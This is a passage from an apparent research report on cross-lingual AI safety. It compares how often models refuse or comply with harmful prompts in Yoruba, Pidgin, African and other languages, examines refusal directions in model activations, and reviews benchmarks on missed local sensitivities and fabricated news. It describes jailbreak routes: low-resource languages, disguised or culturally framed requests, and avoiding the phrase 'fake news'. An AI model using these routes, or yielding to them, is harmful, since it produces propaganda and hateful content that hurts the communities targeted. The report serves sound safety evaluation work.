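- comprehension rate = *N*<sub>understood</sub> / *N*<sub>total</sub>

The cross-lingual safety gap is the attack success rate in a language minus the rate in English. A positive gap means the model gave harmful responses more often in that language than in English. Each cell below gives the rates for English, Yoruba and Pidgin, in that order.

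| Model | Refusal rate | Attack success rate | Comprehension rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.69 / 0.55 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.06 / 0.12 | 0.98 / 0.92 / 0.98 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.47 / 0.01 / 0.37 | 0.18 / 0.41 / 0.23 | 0.50 / 0.72 / 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 / 0.00 / 0.36 | 0.16 / 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.74 / 0.31 / 0.68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.34 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.28 | 0.99 / 0.08 / 0.87 |
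| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 / 0.00 / 0.08 | 0.34 / 0.11 / 0.46 | 0.82 / 0.08 / 0.50 |
| Aya 101 | 0.05 / 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.60 / 0.25 / 0.48 | 0.68 / 0.28 / 0.52 |

GPT-4o Mini had the largest positive gap, +0.23 in Yoruba. It understood most of the Yoruba prompts and refused almost none, so the gap is largely a failure of refusal. Qwen3 32B understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts, which may be why it appears to be the safest model in Yoruba, with an attack success rate of 0.01. In Pidgin, which it mostly understood, its attack success rate was 0.28, about twice its English rate.

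For political manipulation, the six models together refused 40% of the prompts in English, 32% in Pidgin and 12% in Yoruba. Their attack success rates also fell, from 0.29 in English to 0.27 in Pidgin and 0.17 in Yoruba. The lower rate in Yoruba is not evidence that its speakers were better protected, because the models showed understanding of only 38% of the Yoruba prompts. In Yoruba, 71% of the responses were neither refusals nor harmful, compared with 31% in English. Many of those Yoruba responses were probably useless. Anyanwu and colleagues describe one model that repeated the prompt several times and another that repeatedly produced the same greeting.

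Cultural stereotypes are the category closest to the story that the Ruvani burn what others build. They had the highest attack success rate in Pidgin, at 0.44, compared with 0.26 in English. Comprehension was 0.86, and models refused only 9% of these prompts. However, the annotators used a broad standard for harm, which included overly positive generalisations about a group.

### Correcting for comprehension

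Aya 101, a model that its developers trained on 101 languages including Yoruba, had an attack success rate of 0.60 in English and 0.25 in Yoruba. The gap of −0.35 looks like a large gain in safety. If every harmful response came from a prompt that the model understood, then dividing attack success by comprehension gives the share of understood prompts that led to harm:

- English: 0.60 / 0.68 = 0.88
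- Yoruba: 0.25 / 0.28 = 0.89

Aya 101 gave harmful responses to nearly nine in ten of the prompts it understood, in either language, so the apparent gain in safety disappears. This is comprehension-masked safety, a low attack success rate that comes from not understanding the request. The Yoruba figure rests on about 34 understood prompts, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 95%. These figures also don't predict how the model would treat the prompts it failed to understand, which may have been harder or different in kind.

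The assumption does not hold for every model. Llama 3.1 8B had a Yoruba attack success rate of 0.11 and a comprehension rate of 0.08, so the annotators must have marked some responses as harmful that showed no understanding. This could happen when a model repeats a hateful prompt word for word, including the slur. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) provides a clear example of harm without understanding. It tested models on derogatory speech in Bangla and English. The models understood the Bangla less well but reproduced the offensive words at the same rate in both languages, 92.83%.

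Refusals also make the models' comprehension rates hard to compare. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 69% of the English prompts and had a comprehension rate of 0.98, so the annotators must have counted nearly all its refusals as understood. GPT-4o Mini refused 47% and had a comprehension rate of 0.50. If its refusals had also counted as understood, it would have both understood and answered only about 3% of the prompts, yet 18% of its responses were harmful answers and the annotators rated 33% helpful. The annotators probably counted few of its refusals as understood, perhaps because a short stock apology doesn't show whether the model understood the question.

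This explains why GPT-4o Mini seemed to understand Yoruba better than English. Counting all its refusals as understood would raise its comprehension to about 0.97 in English and 0.73 in Yoruba. The share of understood prompts that led to harm would then be 0.19 in English and 0.56 in Yoruba, so the correction makes its Yoruba problem look worse. The correction hardly matters for Aya 101, which rarely refused. Even if none of its English refusals had counted as understood, adding them would lower the English share only from 0.88 to 0.82.

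The same division for political manipulation across all six models gives 0.38 in English, 0.44 in Pidgin and 0.45 in Yoruba. With 180 responses per language, these differences could be due to chance. But the English and Pidgin figures are probably too high, because GPT-4o Mini often refused in both languages and the annotators seem to have left many of those refusals out of the comprehension count. Yoruba's real disadvantage may therefore be larger.

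A better method is to test comprehension separately for each request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could recover the goal of a request. They did so for 99.2% of the English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. When they understood a request in one of those languages, they gave harmful responses 71.0% of the time, close to the 67.9% in English. When they did not understand it, the harm rate was 53.7%, compared with 63.8% in English. This supports the correction for Aya 101, because the apparent gain in safety came from requests the models had not understood. But since the harm rate for those requests was still 53.7%, a model that can't restate a request may still pick up enough of it to write something harmful.

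### Newer models and deflected answers

Newer models read widely spoken African languages better, but the same problem remains. To address it, *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels each response to a harmful prompt as harmful, refused or deflected. A deflected response neither does what the user asked nor declines to do it, often because the model appears to have misunderstood. The benchmark covers English and seven African languages, and native speakers corrected the translations. The average rates across 16 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, changed as follows between English and six of the African languages.

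| Response | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Deflected | 6.1% | 20.1% |

On average, attack success barely changed while deflections more than tripled, but the models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.8 refused about 80% of the prompts in both English and the African languages. The refusal rate of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, fell from 81.0% in English to 43.4% in the African languages, and its harmful responses rose from 13.9% to 32.6%.

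Deflection is only a rough sign of poor comprehension, because a model can also deflect to steer a conversation away from harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the prompts in English, a language it certainly understands. Deflections of harmless prompts are better evidence, because those prompts contain no harm to avoid. GPT-5.2 deflected 12% of the harmless prompts in English, 24% in Yoruba and 29% in Amharic, which suggests that it has trouble with Yoruba and Amharic.

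On 343 prompts that people in Nigeria wrote and native speakers adapted to each language, Grok 3 deflected 50% of the time in Amharic, and the newer Grok 4.3 deflected 27% of the time. Harmful responses rose from 13% to 18%. Akinode and colleagues suggest that better comprehension can turn deflected answers into harmful ones. A developer who improves a model's Kesmaran should expect the same risk, and a higher attack success rate after the upgrade would not necessarily mean that the safety training had become weaker.

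The scores for the newest models may be too favourable. Native speakers labelled 25.7% of a sample of GPT-5.2's responses in six African languages as harmful, while GPT-4.1, the judge model, labelled 9.3% of the full set as harmful. The two sets of prompts differ, but across the five models the speakers checked, the judge matched their majority label on only 65% of the sample.

### Does harm learned in English carry over?

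Developers who do most of their safety training in English rely, at least partly, on an argument with four premises:

1. English safety training teaches a model a general idea of harm, beyond particular English phrases.
2. The model represents a Kesmaran request much as it represents an English request with the same meaning.
3. This representation triggers refusal as reliably in Kesmaran as in English.
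4. The harm is apparent from the meaning of the words.

If all four hold, a model that refuses a harmful request in English will refuse its Kesmaran counterpart. Developers no longer consider this safe to assume. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that safety training can degrade in other languages and that translating an English test is not enough.

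The best evidence for a general idea of harm comes from inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers average the activations over many harmful prompts and over many harmless ones, and subtract:

*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result is a refusal direction, a pattern of numbers in the model's activations that grows stronger when the model is about to decline. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated this pattern from English prompts and found that removing it made models stop refusing in other languages too. Patterns calculated from German, Chinese and Thai prompts had much the same effect across the 14 languages in the study. Memorised English phrases could hardly explain this, so the first premise looks sound for the models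 they tested.

A refusal mechanism shared across languages can still fail to activate in some of them. Without any changes to their activations, three models complied with 57% to 83% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba, but under 10% in English. Wang and colleagues found that the models separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, which would weaken the signal to refuse.

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very few resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the work in three more low-resource languages with one of the models, Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Strengthening the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The English direction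 therefore carries over best to Belarusian, a close relative of Russian. These rates count every response that was not a refusal as compliance, even a garbled one, so they overstate how often the model helped.

### How much of the English signal survives

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested the second premise directly in August 2026. They compared activations for English with those for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each language they calculated *r*<sub>lang</sub>, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and measured how much of the English refusal direction it contained:

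retained share = (*r*<sub>en</sub> · *r*<sub>lang</sub>) / (*r*<sub>en</sub> · *r*<sub>en</sub>) × 100

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A retained share of 100 would mean that harmful prompts push the model toward refusal as strongly as they do in English. A share of zero would mean that they don't push it toward refusal at all, and a negative share would mean that they push it away from refusal.

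The team reports this share for three models in the four languages. For literal translations, it was below 10% in eleven of the twelve combinations and negative in six. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%. Native speakers also rewrote the translated prompts with local references and natural phrasing, but this changed the share by no more than about three percentage points in any combination. Language mattered far more than local wording, possibly because the models did not recognise the local references.

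Mistral complied with one harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. This is a refusal failure, since the model clearly understood the request. Other outputs were much harder to classify because models copied prompts, switched languages and corrupted the Amharic script. Oppong and colleagues also warn that the way models split Amharic words into fragments may distort the measurements. Their method is observational, so it shows that the English pattern is weak in these languages but does not prove that this weakness causes the failures.

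*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) is more optimistic about what models recognise. It reports tests of three models of similar size in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of training text but only 43.9% in six languages with little, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. Yet a harmfulness score calculated from the well-resourced languages still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. Scores for harmful prompts were lower in the languages with little training text, so fewer reached the level at which the models usually refuse. On this account, the main weakness is in refusing harmful prompts after recognising them.

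If so, the repair can take little data. The team used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language to adjust a small classifier, which strengthened or weakened the refusal signal as the model answered. In the six languages with little text, refusal of harmful prompts rose to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. The models, especially Qwen, still failed on some prompts that the classifier had correctly flagged.

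The two studies partly measure different things. A weak signal can still score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones, so a retained share of 5% is compatible with good separation. A negative share is harder to reconcile with good separation, and both teams tested Swahili and Amharic on Qwen and Llama models. But they used different prompts, and Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages to find their direction, while Oppong and colleagues used only English. Their harmless prompts were also mostly everyday instructions, which are easy to tell from openly dangerous requests. Neither team tried anything like separating the Harvest Party's posts from the schoolteacher's, which would be a much harder test.

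### LSR and the case of Gemini

In January 2026, Faruna (2026, *LSR*, for Linguistic Safety Robustness) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash still refuses harmful prompts when the language changes. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. Faruna defines the loss as one minus the ratio of a language's refusal rate to the English rate. For Igala that gives 1 − 0.35/0.90 = 0.61, but the published figure is 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates.

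These results are weaker evidence against the English argument than they appear. There were only 14 prompts per language, so one response changes a rate by about seven percentage points. The prompts were also about violence and poisons rather than politics. The English prompts were blunt requests for harmful help, while the local ones had the same aim but were framed as fiction, folklore or history, so a drop in refusals could come from the language, the framing or both. The scoring also relied on English phrases such as "cannot assist", so it could miss a refusal written in Igala.

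Gemini 2.0 Flash, the older model in the Yoruba and Pidgin study, provides counter-evidence. It also refused 55% of the Yoruba prompts, yet only 6% of its Yoruba responses were harmful. Its comprehension rate was 0.92, so poor understanding cannot explain much of the low harm rate. Native speakers judged the responses, and the prompts had the same content in all three languages. A model can therefore refuse 55% of prompts and still produce very little harm, which LSR's keyword scoring would not detect. Gemini's attack success rate was also nearly the same in Pidgin (0.12) as in English (0.13). A model can evidently combine good comprehension with consistent safety, although Anyanwu and colleagues could not determine which part of Gemini's training was responsible.

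Even Gemini's result depends on the fourth premise, because the prompts announced their purpose. *TukaBench* gives some indication of what happens when local context matters more. It adapted 100 harmful English prompts to include African names, institutions and settings, and tested the adapted versions in English before translating them. All nine models in the published comparison gave harmful responses more often to the adapted English versions. The rate rose from 1% to 7% for GPT-5.2, from 2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 3% to 23% for GPT-4o. Trouble reading English can't explain these increases. The models may have lacked local facts, or the added detail may have made the requests seem less blatant, since the adapted prompts were not exact equivalents of the originals.

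## Noticing a local sensitivity without being told

A printer in Kesmara asks a chatbot to lay out a Harvest Party leaflet with a map of the polling stations, two colours to save ink, and the slogan "A clean river by spring" across the front. In 1958, "cleaning the river" referred to an expulsion. The model might have explained this correctly if the printer had asked what the phrase meant then. But the printer asked about layout, so the model sets the slogan in large type and recommends blue as one of the colours, without mentioning the expulsion.

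To test whether a model notices a local sensitivity without being told, a tester has to put the sensitive detail in a task about something else and see whether the model mentions it.

### Harmful requests and everyday tasks in ten countries

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) pairs such a test with a test of refusal. It covers the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, each in one language. Its 5,500 items include 1,000 everyday tasks that contain a local sensitivity and 4,500 disguised harmful requests.

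For the everyday tasks, a model with web search collected customs, taboos and legal risks, from unlucky gifts to laws against insulting a monarch. Two native speakers per country, who had each lived there for at least 15 years, independently discarded unsuitable candidates and ranked the rest. They kept 20 sensitivities per country. Each appears in one short, direct query about an action that the writer doesn't realise would break the norm, and in five longer scenarios where that action is a small part of a larger task. Neither kind of prompt asks about the norm itself. In Türkiye, for example, throwing bread away is disrespectful. A direct query might ask which bin stale loaves go in, while a scenario might ask for a cleaning rota that includes throwing them out.

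The harmful requests cover 50 topics per country. Half are shared across countries, such as election disinformation, and half are specific to the country, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, a lump-sum housing deposit in South Korea. Native speakers chose three requests per topic, and an attacking model wrote three disguised versions of each. The team kept versions that had worked on one of three older models, so the results measure resistance to difficult cases, not how often an ordinary malicious user succeeds.

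GPT-5.2 judged the responses. Besides the attack success rate, which here includes partial and indirect help, the team reports two rates:

- neutral-safe rate = *N*<sub>irrelevant</sub> / *N*<sub>requests</sub> × 100
- cultural sensitivity rate = *N*<sub>noticed</sub> / *N*<sub>engaged</sub> × 100

The neutral-safe rate counts irrelevant or incoherent replies to harmful requests, and any other reply that is not harmful counts as a proper refusal. The cultural sensitivity rate is the share of scenarios a model engaged with in which it explicitly recognised the problem. GPT-5.2 agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of sampled responses to harmful requests and 87.6% of sampled responses to scenarios.

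### From 83% to 50%

On average, ten leading models of early 2026 recognised 83.2% of the sensitivities in direct queries and 49.9% in scenarios. Every model did worse on the scenarios.

| Model | Recognised in direct query (%) | Noticed in scenario (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5 | 76.1 | 43.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4 | 68.2 | 2.8 |
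| GPT-5.4 | 84.9 | 64.4 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.9 | 60.4 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.3 | 42.8 | 59.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.9 | 25.4 | 30.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 69.8 | 13.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.8 | 11.5 | 92.0 |

GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored equally well on direct queries, but GPT-5.4 noticed the sensitivities buried in scenarios two and a half times as often. Dividing a model's scenario score by its direct score roughly estimates how much of its knowledge it uses unprompted. This assumes that a model never notices in a scenario what it misses in a direct query. The estimate is 83% for Claude Opus 4.6, 30% for Grok 4.20 and 20% for Llama 4 Maverick.

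Part of the drop may have other causes. The scenarios are longer and framed differently, and Choi and colleagues caution against attributing the whole gap to one factor. A model might also recognise a problem but judge it not worth mentioning, which would count as a miss.

The direct scores may overstate models' knowledge, because some models readily affirm that a norm applies. When *ScopeBench* (2026) asked about one country at a time, models from the Llama and Mistral families affirmed nearly a third of country-specific norms for the wrong countries. This tendency would not lower a model's score on *XL-SafetyBench*, where every scenario contains a real mistake and a model that always gave a warning would get a perfect score.

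### Which sensitivities models miss

Models noticed 69.5% of the buried sensitivities in the United States and 59.8% in South Korea, but only 38.5% in Türkiye and 37.7% in India. The other six countries fell between 44% and 53%. With one language per country, the test can't fully separate weak Hindi from weak knowledge of India, but two comparisons suggest that language is not the main reason for the gaps between countries. In seven of the countries, the scenarios were also run in English, and the models averaged 47.5% in both English and the local languages. English raised the rate by one to four points in Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan, and lowered it by one to six in Spain, France and Germany. On a general knowledge test in all ten languages, the models did worst in Korean, yet they noticed a larger share of the sensitivities in South Korea than in any other country except the United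 States.

Models did best on legal traps, at 56.3%, and worst on symbolic taboos such as unlucky numbers, colours and homophones, at 31.5%. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed only 54.7% of the symbolic ones. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because laws are written down in many documents, while symbolic meanings mostly go unstated. "A clean river by spring" is much more like an unlucky colour than a law, so the symbolic score is probably the better guide to how models would treat it.

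General manners can sometimes make up for missing local knowledge. *CultureForest* (2026) describes a model that correctly judged it inappropriate to renegotiate a price after formally confirming it. The model could judge this without citing the local norm because such renegotiation is a breach of trust almost anywhere. However, no general rule of conduct would warn a printer against promising a clean river.

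### Why knowledge goes unused

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) describes two ways a model can fail to act on what it knows. It may know about a risk in general but not recognize it in a concrete case, or it may recognize the risk and proceed anyway. In Kesmara, the model might not connect the leaflet with 1958, or it might make the connection and still print the slogan. *XL-SafetyBench* can't distinguish these failures because it scores only the final answer.

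*GrandGuard* (2026), which tests chatbots' advice to elderly users, measures the gap between recognising a risk and responding safely. For each model, it takes the share of prompts the model labelled unsafe when asked to judge them and subtracts the share of its responses that were safe. Many models recognised more risks than they handled safely. Only the Claude Sonnet models combined high recognition with consistently safe answers.

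Sometimes a model can infer a user's local context but applies it only if told to work it out before answering. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested this with units of measurement, which have a clear right answer in each country. Each test conversation hinted at the user's country, for example by naming a French shop, and ended with a question about a picture, such as what temperature it showed. With one hint, the best model in each family named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two hints almost always. The models were much less likely to answer in that country's units. When the prompt told them to work out the user's background first, they chose the right units about as often as they identified the country, although smaller models still fell short.

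*R1-ACT* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, behaved more safely when a prompt reminded them to use what they already knew about harm. Both results, however, come from favourable conditions. A question about temperature forces the model to choose a unit, but a model can write a leaflet without considering whether its slogan has a political history.

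A user can also steer a model away from what it knows. *The Culture Within* (2026) gave models a scenario together with a false statement of the local norm. When the statement didn't name the country, Llama and Gemma models resisted it in 28.4% and 25.7% of their answers. Naming the country didn't make any of the three models tested more likely to resist, even though it should have helped them check the statement, and two of them followed the false norm more often. A party worker who writes "in Kesmara we say this about litter" might therefore stop a model from raising a meaning it would otherwise have noticed.

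Models may notice even less when they act on a user's behalf. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes CASA, a 2024 test in which models shopped online and used discussion forums. The models showed awareness of under 10% of the relevant norms and violated over 40%. Those models are long out of date, and *XL-SafetyBench* offers no newer comparison because it tests only single written answers.

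### Refusing and noticing are different abilities

Across the ten models in *XL-SafetyBench*, those that resisted harmful requests better also tended to notice more sensitivities. The correlation between attack success and noticing was −0.74, but this was largely due to three open-weight models, two of which did very badly at both resisting and noticing. Among the seven closed models, the correlation was −0.27, which is not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the two abilities are unrelated, because with only seven models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive.

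A model can notice many local sensitivities and still be vulnerable to attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the most sensitivities, yet 43.4% of the attacks on it succeeded. Grok 4.20 resisted attacks better than Gemini but noticed only a third as many sensitivities. Results by country show a similar pattern. Models noticed more sensitivities in South Korea than anywhere except the United States, but they gave harmful responses to 52.8% of the South Korean attacks, the second-highest rate after the United Arab Emirates.

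A likely reason is that refusal depends on signs of bad intent. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tested models on questions paired with images, where the danger lay in the consequences of an answer. GPT-5.1 failed on 34.5% of the original questions but on only 1.5% after the testers rewrote them to state a malicious purpose. The printer's request contains no such sign. To object, the model has to recall a fact about a harmless-looking phrase without being asked for it.

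A model that suspects a malicious purpose can refuse without understanding every local detail. This may also explain why attacks in *XL-SafetyBench* succeeded about as often on country-specific topics (45.3%) as on topics shared by all countries (44.2%). The comparison probably understates the effect of local content, however, because the shared topics also mentioned local banks, apps and institutions.

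### Models built for one country

Models trained mainly on a local language, such as Korean or Turkish, can still miss the local sensitivities that American models miss. Choi and colleagues tested 27 country-specific models, three from each country except the United States. Eight noticed none of the sensitivities buried in the test scenarios, and the best, South Korea's EXAONE-236B, noticed 30%. RigoChat-7B, a Spanish model, engaged with all 100 scenarios and missed the problem in every one.

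Size and general ability explain some of this, since many of the models are small. But A.X-K1, a very large South Korean model, scored 82.4% on the general knowledge test in Korean, close to GPT-5.4's 84.6%, and it noticed only 7% of the South Korean sensitivities, while GPT-5.4 noticed 75%. Fluency in a language and broad knowledge evidently don't ensure that a model raises a local problem unprompted.

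Most of the country-specific models were also easy to attack, with an average attack success rate of about 62%. Seven had rates below 35%, and the table shows how they responded to the other requests.

| Model | Country | Harmful (%) | Irrelevant or incoherent (%) | Properly refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0 | 62.9 | 29.1 |
| Teuken-7B | Germany | 17.6 | 54.4 | 28.0 |
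| Kumru-2B | Türkiye | 17.6 | 44.7 | 37.7 |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2 | 72.7 | 3.1 |
| SOLAR-100B | South Korea | 32.0 | 33.1 | 34.9 |
| Iberian-7B | Spain | 32.9 | 27.1 | 40.0 |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7 | 1.6 | 63.7 |

The first four models gave more useless replies than refusals, so much of their apparent safety comes from failing to understand the requests. Param2-17B refused only 3.1% of them. CroissantLLM and Kumru-2B also scored no better than chance on the general knowledge test, which suggests that they have trouble giving a usable answer to anything. Sarvam-105B, by contrast, refused most requests and rarely replied with nonsense. Yet Param2-17B would look safer than Sarvam-105B, the other Indian model, if the two were judged by attack success alone.

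Across all 27 models, the correlation between the attack success rate and the neutral-safe rate was −0.81. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because each response is either harmful, irrelevant or a proper refusal, and the three shares add up to 100%. If every model refused at the same rate, the harmful and irrelevant shares would have a fixed sum, so their correlation would be exactly −1 whatever caused the irrelevant replies. The breakdown for each model is therefore better evidence than the correlation. Even the breakdown only suggests poor comprehension, because annotators did not check whether each response showed understanding, unlike in the Yoruba and Pidgin study.

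### From customs to political codes

The everyday scenarios in *XL-SafetyBench* cover customs and laws but not party politics. Its harmful requests include politics, but the model only has to refuse them. The drop from 83% to 50% would apply to political narratives only if models knew the relevant codes about as well as they know customs, and overlooked them about as often when a task is about something else.

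Some political codes are better documented than any rule about gifts, so models may do better on those. They may do worse on a provincial slogan like "cleaning the river", because its meaning may never have appeared online, whereas a model could find the sensitivities in the test by searching the web. Political codes also change quickly, while the taboo on discarding bread stays the same from year to year. Breaking a custom is a mistake whoever does it, but the Kesmaran slogan can be a threat or an invitation depending on the speaker. Models may also be more reluctant to mention an ethnic expulsion than an unlucky colour, but none of these tests examined that.

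Earlier researchers studying political dog whistles (phrases with a second meaning for insiders) mostly asked models to explain them. *IYKYK* (2025) reports that Mendelsohn and colleagues got better explanations when the prompt included hints such as a definition of "dog whistle". They used only five examples to test whether models could spot the phrases in real use.

Jang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *CuRSE-Bench*, came closer to testing political codes directly. In November 2026 they published 10,709 English descriptions of images that look ordinary to outsiders but have a harmful meaning in one of six world regions. About a quarter were political, relying on cues such as numbers, colours, gestures and slogans. At least one native speaker from the region confirmed that each description was harmful there. The team then asked Qwen3.5-27B to rate how strongly each one expressed a named kind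 of harm, on a scale from 0 to 10. It did so once with no regional information and once in the role of an expert on the region, with a general description of the region's history and society. The difference between the two scores,

Δ = *s*<sub>regional</sub> − *s*<sub>blind</sub>

estimates how much harm the judge misses without regional context. The average was 0.82 points, and −0.02 for descriptions whose harm is obvious anywhere. Politics was the only category with a significant difference in all six regions, from 0.97 points in the Middle East to 2.15 in East Asia.

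The regional description never included the meaning of the item being scored. The model must therefore have supplied much of that meaning from its own knowledge, which it had not fully used until the prompt described the region. In a simpler version of the test on the East Asian items, the difference was 0.06 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.53 for a 32-billion-parameter one, probably because the smaller model had less knowledge to draw on.

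The expert role also told the model to look for hidden meanings, which could have raised its scores by itself. To check this, the team kept the East Asian role and changed only the description. The average score was 7.67 with the East Asian description, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with the European one. The East Asian description helped, but it added only about 0.2 points compared with no description, so the role and its instructions may account for much of the rest of the increase. For politics, the team had no descriptions with obvious harm to compare, which makes it harder to rule out that the expert role simply made the model more suspicious of political images.

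Even the judge without regional information had been told to look for political harm, and it rated the full set of descriptions 6.92 out of 10 on average. Jang and colleagues conclude that their test understates what a model would miss without that instruction. The chatbot designing the leaflet is given only a request for two colours and a map, with no instruction to look for political harm and no expert role.

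## Writing a false narrative on request and repeating one in an answer

The Harvest Party worker who made up the arrest of a Ruvani man near the burned warehouse asks a chatbot to write a full news article about it. The grandmother who forwarded the rumour asks the same chatbot why the police let the arsonist go. The chatbot should decline to write the article, but it should answer the grandmother without accepting that there was an arsonist or an arrest.

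The worker's request and the grandmother's question require different abilities from the model. If the worker admits that the story is invented, the model can decline without knowing anything about the fire. The grandmother believes what she read, and nothing in her question shows that the rumour is false, so the model has to know or find out that no one was arrested. A model can therefore refuse every open request for propaganda and still confirm the rumour to someone who asks in good faith. It can also correct the grandmother and then write the worker's article as if it were a creative exercise.

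The worker can make his request harder to recognise by presenting the arrest as fact and asking only for help with the wording. The model then needs the same local knowledge to refuse him as it needs to correct her.

### Fabricated news in 34 regions

*JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) tested whether models write false news about 34 regions in 22 languages. For each of a set of real local news articles, GPT-5 picked a plausible motive for distorting it (financial, political, social or psychological) and wrote a request from a template that native speakers had translated. This produced about 300,000 requests, each in the language of the article. The plain version asks for a news article based on the real one, but with invented details that contradict it. A labelled version asks for the same falsehoods, with an added instruction that calls the task fake news.

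The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered fluently and without refusing.

| Model | Plain request (%) | Labelled as fake news (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.2 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 49.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude 4 | 47.3 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 64.1 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 67.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.2 | 19.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 60.6 | 18.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 65.8 | 20.3 |

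The label "fake news" cut compliance by 69% to 80%, depending on the model. All nine models had evidently learned to refuse requests that used the term, but they refused much less reliably when a request described the same thing without it, and a party worker has no reason to use it. When the team disguised the requests, compliance rose to between 75% and 86%.

These percentages count every fluent response that did not refuse, including any article that kept to the facts. The team's ratings of harm suggest that such articles were not typical. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 acted as judges and rated the articles from 0 to 4 on eight qualities, such as how far an article contradicted its source, how professional it looked and how strongly it urged readers to act. For plain requests, average ratings were 2.7 to 3.1 for the three commercial models and 2.1 to 2.5 for the six open-weight ones.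 The commercial models refused more often, but when they complied they wrote more effective fabrications. Part of that difference may be because the judges were also rating their own articles.

### Stronger defences for American news

Articles about the United States received the lowest harm ratings, and articles about English-speaking regions were generally rated less harmful than the rest. The paper's abstract has this reversed, but the results section is clear. These ratings don't measure how often the models refused. One of the eight ratings was how hard an article's claims are to check. A judge model that knows little about Slovenia may find a Slovenian fabrication harder to check than an American one, so some of the regional gap could reflect what the judges know.

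For the regions where the news was in another language, Kaneko and colleagues translated the article and the request into English. They found no significant improvement, with changes of at most 0.16 in either direction, which suggests that language isn't the main problem. A developer who translates Kesmaran requests into English should therefore not expect American levels of protection.

The test leaves out many of the places where false news is most dangerous. To limit misuse, the team excluded politically unstable regions and those with laws specifically against fake news, and used only articles from August 2020 to November 2021. Most of the remaining regions are wealthy. South Africa is the only African one, and its articles are in English. The team might well have excluded a province where one party's founders once expelled a minority, on the grounds that it was unstable. Kaneko and colleagues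 also warn that the old articles may make models look better than they are, because a model that learned the true account in training can more easily spot a fabrication that contradicts it.

Developers may have given fake news too little attention. The team had GPT-5 search seven public datasets used for safety training and testing, and it found 1,397 items about fake news, compared with 17,558 about toxic language and 16,159 about social bias. The paper gives the share for fake news as 0.33%, but the dataset sizes it lists add up to 517,787 items, not the published total of 417,787, so the share should be 0.27%.

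The datasets hold about twelve times as many examples of toxic language or of bias as of fake news, but this imbalance seems to have a much smaller effect on refusals. When the team rewrote its requests to ask for toxic or biased text instead, compliance fell by only about two to five percentage points. Safety training on one kind of harm may carry over to others, or companies may train on private examples in very different proportions.

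### Can a model detect its own fabrications?

A model that could recognise its own false articles might also be able to stop itself from delivering them. Kaneko and colleagues showed each model fabricated articles that it had written, along with the real articles behind them, and asked whether each one contained false information. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged articles that really were false) and recall (the share of false articles that the model flagged):

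F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

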